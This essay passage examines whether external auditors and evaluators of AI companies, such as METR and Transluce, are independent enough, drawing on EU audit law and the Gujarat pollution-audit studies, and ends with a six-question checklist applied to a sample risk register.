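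Transluce's published terms also give it no power to stop a release. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on real decisions.

### When the law requires an auditor

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they met their duties, including the duty to assess systemic risks. Each platform chooses its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. The law bans fees that depend on the result and excludes auditors who have recently sold the platform other services. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

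These rules prevent a platform from openly paying for a good result, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of further work. Assigning auditors at random would make that much harder. The EU instead lets the company choose its auditor, which is common. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but much harder to tell whether the auditor considers harm to outsiders.

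### Cost, secrecy and captured auditors

Companies can reasonably object that these checks are expensive. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the Gujarat reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. Six specialists working inside an AI company for months will cost far more, and a small firm with a simple product couldn't afford them.

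Random checks can keep the cost down. A regulator could repeat the measurements behind one rating in five and penalise companies whose ratings are badly wrong. If a company saves $1 million by understating a harm and has a 20 percent chance of getting caught, a penalty of more than $5 million makes honesty cheaper. The company must be able to pay the penalty, and the regulator needs some way to measure the harm. Many effects of AI can't be measured with anything as simple as a sample of waste water.

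Trade secrets are a stronger objection to publishing evidence about some harms than others. If publishing Anthropic's evidence would help careless rivals build dangerous models sooner, secrecy could protect outsiders. A company seems less likely to reveal trade secrets by publishing how many people complained about fake pictures of themselves, or how much its turbines pollute the air. Where secrecy is justified, a company can give the full report to a regulator, and the evaluator can tell the public which conclusions rely on unpublished evidence.

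Some critics think the evaluators are too close to the companies to check them effectively. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not meaningfully independent and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

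METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is evidence against complete capture, but it is not conclusive, because an evaluator could be frank about a threshold and still be lenient about a finding that would stop a release. Gyges makes a stronger case about authority, since a government can give a bank examiner powers that the bank cannot take away.

The Gujarat results suggest that rules can improve auditors' behaviour even if the auditors stay the same. But random assignment works best with many qualified auditors, and Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. Few organisations can examine an advanced AI model, and one of them, METR, is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Choosing at random from a handful of groups whose members know each other and the companies' staff would achieve much less. Governments could help by paying to train more evaluators, including some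 with no ties to the industry.

Audits can also become a formality. The old system in Gujarat had certificates, deadlines, a standard form and the threat of closure for plants that didn't submit a report, but it still produced false numbers. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls that day. The backchecks were unannounced, which made them harder to prepare for.

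*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it. For other findings, a short fixed period would be enough, and the assessor should publish the original problem as well as the repair. Otherwise, readers will see that the company has no outstanding problems but won't learn how often its own ratings were wrong.

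### A short check for readers

Someone outside the organisation can learn a lot from an assessment by asking six questions about it. For example, imagine a company whose navigation app uses AI to find faster routes for lorries. Its risk register has this entry:

*Disruption from rerouting. Affected: drivers and haulage firms. Likelihood: medium. Severity: 1 out of 5 (claims below $100,000). Overall: low. Evidence: no complaints in 12 months. Reviewed by: our consultants. Approved by: head of product. Last year's rating: low.*

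| Question | What the entry tells a reader |
|---|---|
| Who is on the list of affected people? | Drivers and haulage firms, but not the people who live along the new routes or the children who walk to school there |
| Whose losses set the severity scale? | The company's, because the scale measures legal claims |
| What data support the low rating? | Only a lack of complaints, although residents woken by lorries have no way to know which app sent them |
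| Who paid for the review? | The company, which also chose the consultants |
| Who can overrule the rating? | Nobody outside the company, as far as the entry shows |
| What happened after earlier ratings? | The entry doesn't say, so the reader has to find out elsewhere |

The company has estimated only what rerouting might cost it in claims, so its "low" rating is almost no evidence of how much the residents are harmed. These answers don't prove that the harm is large, though, and "low" could be right if the lorries use a wide road with few houses.

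A reader may be able to answer the question about earlier ratings without the company's help. Suppose the local council counts traffic and finds that the number of lorries on one residential street rose from 40 to 90 a night in the year after the previous "low" rating. The company should then have to explain why it has given the same rating again.
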